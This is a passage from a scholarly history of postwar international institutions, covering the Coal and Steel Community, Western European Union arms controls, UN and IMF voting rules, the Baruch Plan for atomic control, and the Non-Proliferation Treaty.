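Whether the 1951 coal and steel treaty was a contract or an imposition depends on the baseline, as with the Petersberg Agreement. West Germany gained compared with its position in 1950, but compared with a country that had never been occupied, it was accepting limits on its industry to get rid of worse ones. Two facts still favour calling the treaty a contract. Italy and the Benelux countries accepted the same obligations although no foreign body controlled their coal and steel, so the terms were not just a milder penalty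 for Germany. And in 1957, two years after the occupation regime ended, West Germany founded the much broader European Economic Community with the same five partners, although nobody was then threatening to put the Ruhr back under international control.

West Germany could have refused the treaty in 1951, although refusing would have hurt its interests. Its bargaining position was also improving as its allies came to want German soldiers. The treaty therefore counts as delegation by the definition used here, though it is not a clear case.

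Britain was much freer to refuse. France wanted every participant to accept the principle of a High Authority before the talks began, and at the start of June 1950 it gave Britain about a day to decide. The Labour government, which had nationalised coal and was about to nationalise steel, declined. The worst it faced was the others going ahead without it. This was a mild form of Gruber's go-it-alone power, and it eventually had some effect, since Britain applied to join the European Economic Community in 1961. The United States had wanted Britain to take part in European integration too, but its pressure was not enough to make a victor delegate authority.

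### The European army

In September 1950, with the Korean War under way, the United States asked its allies to let West Germany rearm. The French premier, René Pleven, answered in October with a plan modelled on Schuman's. German soldiers would serve in a European army, so that West Germany would contribute troops without an army of its own. On 27 May 1952 the same six countries signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community.

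The Defence Community would have merged most of the member states' forces in Europe under a common nine-member executive. France could keep separate forces for its overseas territories. The treaty also restricted the production of certain weapons in "strategically exposed" areas, which in practice meant West Germany.

West Germany and the Benelux countries ratified the European Defence Community treaty, but the French National Assembly rejected it on a procedural motion on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264. The Communists and most of the Gaullists opposed it, and the Socialists were split. Many opponents objected that France would lose its national army while German soldiers returned, and that Britain would not be a member. The plan also seemed less urgent after Stalin's death in March 1953 and the end of the Korean War that July.

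The French parliament's rejection of the Defence Community is a rough test of the explanations for the coal and steel treaty. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of policy towards Europe if the plan failed, and many federalists wanted it at least as much as they had wanted the High Authority. American pressure and federalist ideas together did not persuade the parliament. The army plan also offered France no material gain comparable to Ruhr coke, which supports Milward's view. The explanation that France was losing control remains plausible too, because within eight weeks of the vote the French government agreed to a West German army. France could no longer prevent German rearmament, but it could refuse to merge its own forces. A single comparison can't settle the matter, since armies are more central to sovereignty than steelworks.

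### Arms control in the Western European Union

An enlarged version of the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 alliance of Britain, France and the Benelux countries, took the place of the Defence Community. West Germany and Italy joined the alliance, renamed Western European Union, under agreements signed in Paris on 23 October 1954. These agreements also brought West Germany into NATO and ended the occupation regime. In the treaty's preamble, the members replaced a passage about what to do if Germany returned to "a policy of aggression" with a promise to encourage European integration. Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) includes both versions.

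Some limits applied to every member on the Continent. Each accepted a ceiling on the forces it would place under NATO command and needed the consent of all the others to exceed it. Most of the ceilings came from an agreement attached to the failed Defence Community treaty. Each member also had to declare the tanks, heavy guns, missiles, warships and combat aircraft it held on the mainland.

Only West Germany gave up the right to make whole classes of weapons. Adenauer declared in London on 3 October 1954 that it would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. He also renounced the production of several conventional weapons:

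- long-range and guided missiles, apart from short-range anti-aircraft missiles;
- influence mines, which a passing ship sets off without touching them;
- warships of more than 3,000 tons, submarines of more than 350 tons and nuclear-powered warships;
- strategic bombers.

The Council of Western European Union could relax the limits on these conventional weapons by a two-thirds majority, if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended it. There was no similar procedure for atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

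The atomic clause covers only manufacture in West Germany, though *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), from German History in Documents and Images, describes it as a voluntary renunciation of development, production and use. The country could therefore still help make such weapons elsewhere, and it soon explored doing so. Raflik's *Arms control* recounts that the French and West German defence ministers signed a secret agreement on joint weapons work in January 1957, and that the two countries signed another with Italy in November. France's defence minister also invited German researchers to work in French institutes. The other members of the Western European Union learned of the November agreement only after it was signed.

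German officers had used the same gap in the 1920s, when they trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. In the 1950s the foreign partner was France, whose fears had led to the controls. Charles de Gaulle stopped the nuclear part of this cooperation after he returned to power in 1958, and West Germany later accepted a broader renunciation of nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

"Voluntary" is also too strong a word for the renunciation, because West Germany needed the Paris agreements to end the occupation and France would not have accepted them without arms limits. Tanner, however, overstates the compulsion when he groups these controls with the coercive and unilateral measures that victors have placed on defeated states. West Germany received an army, NATO membership and a vote on any later change. The arrangement was a bargain, although one side still had some of an occupier's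 powers.

### Inspection in practice

An Agency for the Control of Armaments, with about twenty experts in Paris, checked that members kept to the limits. It examined their declarations and budgets, compared them with information from NATO, and sent out inspectors in groups of three. The inspectors had a right to free access to factories and depots on demand, and the treaty required spot checks at irregular intervals instead of routine visits. If the agency reported a violation, the Council would decide by majority vote what to do.

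The inspectors could not use these powers in full. John Hughes Hallett, a British member of parliament who reported on the agency to Western European Union's assembly, explained why in a debate printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 1959 vol 615 cc1705-11* (1959). The governments had signed a convention in 1957 to protect private firms against abuses by inspectors, but none had ratified it. Until it came into force, inspectors could visit a factory only if the government and the firm agreed, which gave both notice. The governments had also not fixed the size of internal security forces, so the agency had to accept whatever figure each country declared.

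CVCE's *Armaments control*, a catalogue of archival documents, shows that the convention was still not in force in 1963. The catalogue also includes the agency's report on visits to French factories in spring 1958. The inspectors wrote that relations had been very friendly, but only because they had accepted the limits that the French authorities set.

West Germany, which the controls were meant to restrain, caused little trouble. It did not complete its planned twelve divisions until the end of 1963, though France had feared it would exceed its ceiling. Most of the disputes were between Britain and France. Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and West Germany. The agency may have helped, but so did the common market, NATO and American troops. The ceilings were hardly tested if West Germany was struggling to reach them.

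### What Britain and France escaped

Britain got the agency's inspections confined to mainland Europe, which exempted its own territory. In return, it promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most of its partners, except in an overseas emergency. If the cost became too great, it could ask NATO to review the finances. Alfred Cahen, a later secretary-general of Western European Union, called the promise a turning point in British history. But in 1957, Britain decided to withdraw troops and rely more on nuclear weapons. It also limited inspection of its depots on the mainland by classifying them as NATO facilities.

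France escaped the control that would have mattered most to it, a cap on its nuclear arsenal set by its partners. Under Article III of the protocol on armaments, once a member on the mainland had begun "effective production" of atomic, biological or chemical weapons, the Council would decide by majority vote how many it could keep there. Hughes Hallett called the article a model of bad drafting, because it did not define effective production and seemed to let each government declare when it had begun.

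France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960. A year later its ambassador in London, Jean Chauvel, told the Council that circumstances had changed since 1954. The French government argued that the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe outside Western European Union's control, so any limit would fall on France alone. In February 1962 the British minister Edward Heath told Parliament that the conditions for applying the article had still not been met, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 February 1962 vol 654 cc397-8* (1962).

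That October Chauvel's successor, Geoffroy de Courcel, found his partners losing patience and suggested a new argument, that the article discriminated against France. The complaint was strange because the French government had wanted West Germany to give up the same weapons altogether. British officials replied in a 1963 draft on the whole treaty that unequal provisions were not discriminatory if the overall bargain was balanced.

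The dispute never led to effective control. In 1975 France refused to show inspectors its Pluton missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead. In 1979 the agency noted that it regularly inspected similar equipment in other countries, so exempting France would discriminate against them. The article formally required West Germany's partners to match its restraint with limits of their own, but nobody was prepared to force France to comply. A British newspaper had already warned in 1963 that West Germany might use France's refusal to comply as a reason to drop its own obligations, but West Germany did not do so, even though it had a stronger argument than France.

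### The end of the special limits

The Council relaxed limits on conventional weapons as early as 1958. In May it let West Germany make guided anti-tank missiles, and in October it allowed a training ship of up to 5,000 tons, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 February 1959 vol 600 cc39-40W* (1959). The printed treaty lists six amendments to the limits on warships between 1958 and 1973, although a British minister later counted five in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 July 1980 vol 989 c265W* (1980). The Council unanimously removed the remaining limits on warships on 21 July 1980 and cancelled the restrictions on missiles and bombers on 27 June 1984.

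That October, the members' foreign and defence ministers met in Rome and concluded that most of the agency's original functions had become superfluous. They decided to end its remaining checks on stocks of conventional weapons by 1 January 1986, according to Western European Union's *Document on institutional reform of WEU* (1984). The ministers kept the commitments and controls on atomic, biological and chemical weapons, so the date Tanner gives for the end of the controls on German rearmament, 1986, is correct only for conventional weapons.

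West Germany asked for each relaxation of the production limits through a procedure it had accepted in 1954, and its partners approved. In 1935, by contrast, Germany simply announced that it was bringing back conscription.

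## What the victors delegated and what they kept

In the Coal and Steel Community, France accepted a High Authority that could overrule it. The victors of the two world wars gave up much less in the larger institutions they designed. The League of Nations and the United Nations generally could not bind a leading victor that objected on matters of enforcing the peace. Other members of the International Monetary Fund could outvote the United States on ordinary business, but not on changes to the Fund's rules. The United States offered to give up far more in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed putting atomic energy under an international monopoly, but the plan never took effect.

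### The League Council

The League's Council was to have five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) and four others elected by the Assembly of all members. Article 5 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* required every member at a meeting to agree to a decision, unless the Covenant or the peace treaty provided otherwise. Small countries with temporary seats therefore had the same power to block decisions as the permanent members.

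The victors made an exception to the unanimity rule for Germany, where a majority of the Council could order an arms investigation. The parties' votes also didn't count when the Council reported on a dispute, so it could find against a great power. But even a report that all the other Council members supported only obliged members not to go to war with a party that complied with it.

The League had little power to restrain Japan. In October 1931, thirteen Council members voted to ask Japan to withdraw its troops in Manchuria by a fixed date, but Japan's vote against the resolution blocked it. In February 1933 the Assembly, where Japan could not block the decision, adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League and kept Manchuria.

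The United States never joined the League of Nations. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader, wanted to ratify the Treaty of Versailles only with reservations. Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021) prints them beside the Covenant. Under the reservations, Congress would decide in each case whether to defend another member, and the United States alone would judge whether it had met its obligations before withdrawing. President Wilson told his supporters to reject the treaty with these reservations. On 19 March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed.

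The United States would have had a veto over most Council decisions, so fear of being outvoted explains only part of the opposition. Lodge objected more to the standing promise to protect other members' territory, which applied without any vote. Nobody could punish the Senate for rejecting the treaty, whereas the Allies had not let Germany attach a single reservation to it. In August 1921 the United States signed a separate treaty with Germany that claimed most of the victors' rights under Versailles, including those in the military clauses, without any duties to the League.

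### The veto and the enemy states

The founders of the United Nations dropped the requirement for unanimity but kept a veto for five states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. At first, Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it can still veto sanctions or military action against itself. Changes to the Charter also need ratification by all five, so the other members cannot abolish the veto on their own.

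Ordinary members accepted much greater obligations than they had in the League, because the Charter requires them to carry out the Council's decisions. Many disliked the arrangement. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Australia proposed that the veto should not apply to the peaceful settlement of disputes, and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers had made clear that without the veto there would be no organisation. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the others what rejecting the veto would mean. Membership still counts as delegation despite this hard bargaining, because states could stay out, as Switzerland did until 2002.

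The defeated states were in a different position. Two articles of the Charter, known as the enemy state clauses, apply to any country that fought against one of its signatories in the Second World War:

- **Article 107:** nothing in the Charter invalidates or prevents action that the responsible governments take against such a state as a result of the war.
- **Article 53:** regional alliances normally need the Security Council's permission to use force, but not for measures against a former enemy that returns to a policy of aggression.

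Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter reserved powers to the victors. Article 107 kept the occupations of Germany and Japan outside the Charter's rules, so the four powers could hold supreme authority over Germany without answering to the United Nations. In 1948 the Soviet Union cited the article against its former allies, arguing that the Security Council could not discuss the blockade of Berlin because Germany was a matter for the occupiers. Twenty years later it told West Germany that Articles 53 and 107 still gave it a right to intervene there. The three western powers denied this.

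In 1995 the General Assembly declared the UN Charter's enemy state clauses obsolete by 155 votes to none, and a summit in 2005 resolved to delete them, but they are still in the Charter. In November 2025, during a dispute over Taiwan, China's embassy in Tokyo cited them as grounds for military action against Japan without the Security Council's approval. Japan replied that they were obsolete and that China had voted for the 1995 resolution. The legal argument for using them is weak, but the episode shows the risk of leaving an unused power in a treaty.

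### Votes in proportion to money

The founders of the International Monetary Fund, who met at Bretton Woods in 1944, gave the United States a veto over some decisions through the voting formula, without naming any country. Each member received 250 votes, plus one for every 100,000 dollars of its quota, the sum it paid in. The American quota was 2.75 billion dollars out of 8.8 billion, which gave the United States about 28 percent of the votes. Changes to quotas or to the Fund's rules needed four-fifths of the votes, so the United States was the only country that could block them alone.

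A simple majority settled most other questions, so the other members could in theory have outvoted the United States on loans. They did not do so when the United States blocked lending in the early years, presumably because most borrowers wanted dollars. One provision did threaten the main creditor, because it let members restrict payments in any currency the Fund declared scarce. In the 1940s that currency was bound to be the dollar, but the Fund never made the declaration. The system of official exchange rates depended on the United States exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. President Nixon stopped this exchange in August 1971, and the Fund could not make him resume it.

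Any member could leave the International Monetary Fund by giving written notice. The Soviet Union took part in the Bretton Woods conference but never joined the Fund, and its only penalty was having no access to the Fund's money.

### When the former enemies joined

Germany and its allies had to sign the Covenant in 1919 and 1920 because it formed the first part of their peace treaties. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, signing did not make them members. They had to apply later, as they did after 1945.

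| Institution | Former enemy | Joined | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Austria and Bulgaria | 1920 | Two-thirds vote of the Assembly, guarantees of good conduct, League rules for their armed forces |
| League of Nations | Hungary | 1922 | The same |
| League of Nations | Germany | 1926 | A permanent Council seat, with the Versailles arms limits still in force |
| Monetary Fund | Italy | 1947 | Ordinary membership |
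| Monetary Fund | West Germany and Japan | 1952 | Ordinary membership, with quotas of 330 and 250 million dollars |
| United Nations | Italy, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland | 1955 | Ordinary membership, after a deal that admitted sixteen states |
| United Nations | Japan | 1956 | Ordinary membership, after Soviet vetoes |
| United Nations | West and East Germany | 1973 | Ordinary membership |

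Germany got the best terms in the League, where it received a veto on the Council while Allied inspectors were still in Berlin. No former enemy has received a veto in the United Nations, where the Charter's list of permanent members still reflects who won in 1945. The Monetary Fund admitted West Germany three years before its occupation ended and has adjusted its quotas since. Japan now has the second-largest quota. Because the Fund ties votes to quotas, a defeated state can gain votes as its economy recovers.

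### Why victors bind themselves

The political scientist John Ikenberry explains these institutions with what he calls strategic restraint. In *After Victory* (2001), he begins with a state that emerges from a war far stronger than the rest and knows that its lead will shrink. It could dominate the others, but this would drain its resources and they would resist. Instead, it accepts limits on how it uses its power, and the others commit themselves to rules that suit it and may outlast its lead. They agree because the limits make it less likely that the strong state will either dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry expects more restraint from victors with larger leads and from democracies, whose open politics make their promises easier to check.

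This fits the way institutions grew stronger over time, from the congresses after 1815 to the League and the much denser arrangements after 1945. It is harder to reconcile with the Senate's vote in 1920, when the leading democracy refused to join a body its own president had designed. Ikenberry puts much of the blame on Wilson's beliefs and mistakes, which is reasonable but means the theory explains less. The limits on the victors also held only weakly. Randall Schweller, in a 2001 review of the book in *International Security*, doubted that institutions really restrained the United States. The vetoes in the Security Council and the Monetary Fund support his view, since they protected American freedom of action on the largest questions.

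The international lawyer Gerry Simpson starts from those vetoes in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004). He argues that, since 1815, the strongest states have repeatedly turned their superiority into legal privileges that weaker states accept, which he calls legalised hegemony. In his account, the same states also mark out certain countries as outlaws with fewer rights than the rest. If he is right, victors should exempt themselves from the strongest rules they make and write a lower status for the defeated into law. The Charter, with its veto and its enemy state clauses, closely fits this prediction.

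Simpson's argument works less well where the victors did not keep a privilege for themselves. It does not explain why small states had the same veto as great powers on the League's Council, why the victors gave Germany a permanent seat there after seven years, or why France accepted equal rules for its own steel. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Ikenberry gives a reason for victors to build institutions with their allies and Simpson describes what they hold back when they do.

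The atomic proposal of 1946 is hard for both Simpson and Ikenberry to explain. Simpson's account implies that the United States would not have offered to give up its veto over punishment in this field. Ikenberry's account makes such an offer likely from a democracy with a huge lead, but it also implies that the weaker side would find the offer more attractive than the Soviet Union did.

### The atomic authority

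In January 1946 the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with the eleven Security Council members plus Canada, to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The American proposal took shape in two steps, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces in detail. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, reported in March. Its consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work.

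The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Governments could run power stations on fuel it supplied. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would have a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it substantially. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties for violators. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the March report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties.

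Baruch spoke to the Commission on 14 June 1946. In the text of his speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority should:

- manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, and own what it produced;
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives;
- survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control;
- license and inspect other atomic work, including research reactors;
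- have free access to all countries for its staff.

The monopoly was meant to make inspection easier. Unlike the Versailles inspectors, the Authority's staff would not have to judge a plant's purpose, because any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal. Baruch also wanted the Authority to know more about atomic energy than any government, so that it could recognise a secret bomb programme.

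The plan had a technical weakness. The consultants hoped the Authority could "denature" fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that it could be used in power stations but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this does not work, and Baruch himself warned that the public had overestimated it.

The United States, which had rejected international inspection of its armaments in 1919, was now proposing to give inspectors the right to enter its territory and to let an outside body take over its most valuable weapons plants. But Baruch added that everything was subject to American constitutional processes. The plan would have needed Senate approval, as the Treaty of Versailles had.

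### Punishment without a veto

Baruch listed five offences that deserved serious penalties, including possession of a bomb, seizure of one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for them. He wanted punishment to be quick because he estimated that a government which seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

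Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be war. Other states could decide on war without asking the Security Council, so a violator could not rely on a veto for protection, and abolishing the veto would do nothing to stop a violation.

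The Soviet government also cared about the veto because the United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control organisation to be American in practice. Baruch's rule applied to the United States as well, but the Americans would have lost little by giving up their veto because they could count on most of the votes.

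### The order of the stages

Under Baruch's proposal, control would come into force in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after an effective control system, including punishments, was operating. A survey of uranium and thorium would come near the beginning, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its mines and resources while the United States went on building bombs.

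Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could stop halfway, having lost almost nothing, and keep what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace complained to Truman in July that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The plan asked the Soviets to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda* also asked why Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process.

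The United States also had a security problem. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, the government feared Soviet troops in Europe while its own army was rapidly demobilising, and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Whether the controls or the surrender of the bomb came first, one side would be exposed before the other, and Baruch's plan put the Soviet Union in that position.

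In its *Report to the Security Council* (December 1946), the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which took decisions by majority, proposed to decide when each stage of the process was complete. Under this proposal, the United States could not have formally halted the process alone. In practice, however, no UN vote could have forced it to hand over bombs it had decided to keep.

### The Soviet reply and the December vote

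On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His three-page treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946), would ban atomic weapons first. States would have to destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, which would have disarmed only the United States, since no other state had any. States would punish violators under their own laws. One committee would arrange the exchange of atomic information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council and subject to its veto.

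In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show that the Soviet position changed during the autumn. In October Skobel'tsyn warned that his government appeared to oppose any verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

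Baruch pressed for a decision before the Commission's membership changed at the end of the year. It voted 10–0 on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko objected to ending the veto over punishment but agreed that inspectors could work by majority vote. The two sides were closer on daily inspection than their public quarrel suggested, but they still disagreed about who would disarm first.

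This vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, not in the Security Council, as Zaidi and Dafoe have it. The Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could veto any action on them in the Security Council. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, by which time the plan was effectively dead. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let prohibition and control begin at the same time, according to a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand, but it still rejected the majority's plan.

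### Delegation or control?

By the definition used here, the Baruch Plan was an offer of delegation. The Soviet Union could refuse, and did so without penalty. The United States would have given up authority on a scale that no leading victor had accepted, and in the final stage both countries would have had the same duties.

The plan was also an attempt to bind the side that was behind. Its duties were unequal in the early stages, when the risk of collapse was greatest, and became equal only at the end. Even then, equality would have been incomplete, because American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. A Soviet official could reasonably see the plan as a way to stop his country's programme now in exchange for American disarmament at some later date.

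American officials differed in how seriously they meant the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe think Acheson and Lilienthal's group believed its plan could work. They judge that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise, because it expected the United States to stay far ahead for decades. General Groves, who had run the bomb project, worked secretly to buy up the world's uranium and usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. By mid-1946 Truman had also lost interest, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

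A fairer order of stages would have made the offer more honest, but probably would not have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failure as overdetermined. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets to American bombers, and Stalin would not have allowed it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides, a Soviet Union content with junior status, or leaders much more afraid of an arms race.

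The United States also lacked what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The Coal and Steel Community could start without Britain, but an atomic monopoly had to include the Soviet Union, so the United States needed the consent of the state with the most reason to refuse.

Some people wanted to impose the Baruch Plan by force instead of seeking Soviet consent. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in *If Russia Strikes* (1949) that the United States should demand Soviet acceptance and bomb the country's atomic plants if Moscow refused. The government never tried this. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons but was not strong enough to impose a monopoly on the technology. The public was tired of war, and Soviet armies could have overrun much of Europe in response. American planners did not know where many of the targets were, and the country had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of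 1947 and 50 a year later.

When governments did found an atomic agency, in 1957, they gave it much less power than Baruch had proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities but cannot punish anyone (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. If the board finds that a state has broken the rules, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

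## Binding weaker states without defeating them

The Soviet Union could stop the Baruch Plan by refusing it, but other institutions can go ahead without every state because they are useful to their founders even if some stay out. Strong states can use such institutions to bind weaker ones that they have neither defeated nor threatened.

### How a state can join freely and still lose

Political scientists in the 1990s mostly assumed that states join international institutions because every member gains. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, disputed this. He argued that a state can join voluntarily and still end up worse off than before the institution existed, in three steps:

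1. Some states would profit from a new institution even if others stayed out. Gruber calls this go-it-alone power.
2. When they create it, the old situation disappears for everyone, including states that never agreed to the change.
3. The remaining states can now only choose between joining and exclusion. If exclusion is worse, they join, although they would rather the institution had never existed.

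Suppose that an outsider's position is worth 5 before the institution exists, 3 if it joins and 1 if it stays out.

| Situation | Founders | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 5 | 5 |
| Founders go ahead alone | 6 | 1 |
| Outsider joins | 7 | 3 |

The outsider joins because joining leaves it with 3 and staying out leaves it with 1. Nobody has threatened it, and its parliament may have ratified the treaty in a free vote, but it has still lost 2. Refusing would not restore the old situation, because the founders do better with the institution whether or not the outsider joins. If going ahead alone left the founders with only 4, they would not start without the outsider, and the outsider could keep its 5. The institution in this example also creates no overall gain, since the two sides have 10 between them before and after.

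Because the outsider loses, the agreement is not a contract in Krasner's sense, even if the founders never meant to pressure anyone.

One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada agreed on free trade in 1988. Canadian firms could then sell to Americans on better terms than Mexican firms could, which gave investors a reason to prefer Canada. Gruber argues that Mexico joined the wider agreement, which took effect in 1994, because it could no longer return to the situation before the 1988 agreement.

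His other case is European monetary union. In 1979 France and West Germany led the creation of the European Monetary System, whose exchange-rate mechanism limited how far participating currencies could move against each other. Italy joined the mechanism at once, although it had reason to fear having to follow West German monetary policy. Britain kept the pound out until 1990.

The followers may not have lost as much as Gruber thinks. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, asked for the trade talks, partly because a treaty would make it harder for later governments to undo his economic reforms. His government may have gained while his opponents lost. Britain left the exchange-rate mechanism in 1992 and never adopted the euro, so a large economy could evidently cope with exclusion.

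Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking suggests that they should resist. But he rejected Gruber's explanations of why states now balance less against the strongest and why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. They seem to disagree about how much of modern cooperation Gruber's argument explains, and its cost-benefit reasoning holds either way.

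### The terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A state that tested a bomb later could join only by giving it up. Jonathan Hunt's history, *The Nuclear Club*, describes the five as legacy members of a club that closed to new entrants that day. France and China could join as nuclear-weapon states at any time, and both did so in 1992.

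Non-nuclear members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons, but they must not transfer them to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them. The treaty does not oblige the five to admit inspectors. The United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open their civilian plants to inspection, because other industrial countries complained that inspection would put their own nuclear firms at a disadvantage.

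The non-nuclear states received three promises in return:

- **Peaceful technology (Article IV).** Members have a right to civilian nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.
- **Peaceful explosions (Article V).** They could obtain nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation at a price that excluded research and development. Almost nobody found a practical use for these.
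- **Disarmament (Article VI).** All members must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, with no deadline.

Verdier (2008) writes in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept their promise to disarm. That is slightly harsh, since they and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal.

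A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it needs nobody's permission. West Germany had no such right to leave the Ruhr Authority.

### Collusion between the superpowers

Scholars have usually described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else or as a grand bargain in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that the treaty needed both coercion and voluntary compliance. The superpowers could police only a few states, so most had to comply willingly. But even willing states would have reconsidered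 if their more determined neighbours had been free to arm, so the superpowers had to coerce those few.

Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the American and Soviet governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense. Neither could have managed alone, because a state under American pressure might have turned to Moscow for reactors or protection, and a Soviet ally might have turned to Washington. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty and refrained from helping each other's clients develop a bomb. Their data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply also support the model.

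The superpowers also made staying out less attractive. Verdier explains that the treaty at first let members sell nuclear fuel to outsiders that accepted inspection only of the plant concerned. Members had to accept inspection of everything, so outsiders could get fuel on easier terms. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had a near-monopoly on fuel until 1977, ended this advantage by demanding full inspection from outsiders too. Here the founders deliberately worsened the outsiders' position, whereas in Gruber's example the outsider's position falls to 1 as a side effect of the founders' cooperation.

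In 1975 the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules, much as some governments now coordinate export controls on advanced AI chips. Its seven original members included West Germany and Japan, both non-nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without such a cartel, more sellers enter the market and compete, which makes weapons easier to get.

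Historians disagree about why the superpowers began to cooperate when they did. Coe and Vaynman think the two countries could have had a treaty in the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. In their account, the superpowers changed their minds after France and China built bombs and became difficult allies. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing their work in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), is unconvinced and gives more weight to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left both countries vulnerable and anxious to stabilise Europe. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, similarly sees arms control as a way to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance that might have led to war between the two.

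Nuti argues that Moscow's main concern was always West Germany. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations as saying that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. Nuti repeats the explanation that this was partly because West Germany had already ratified the treaty, but West Germany did not complete ratification until a year later.

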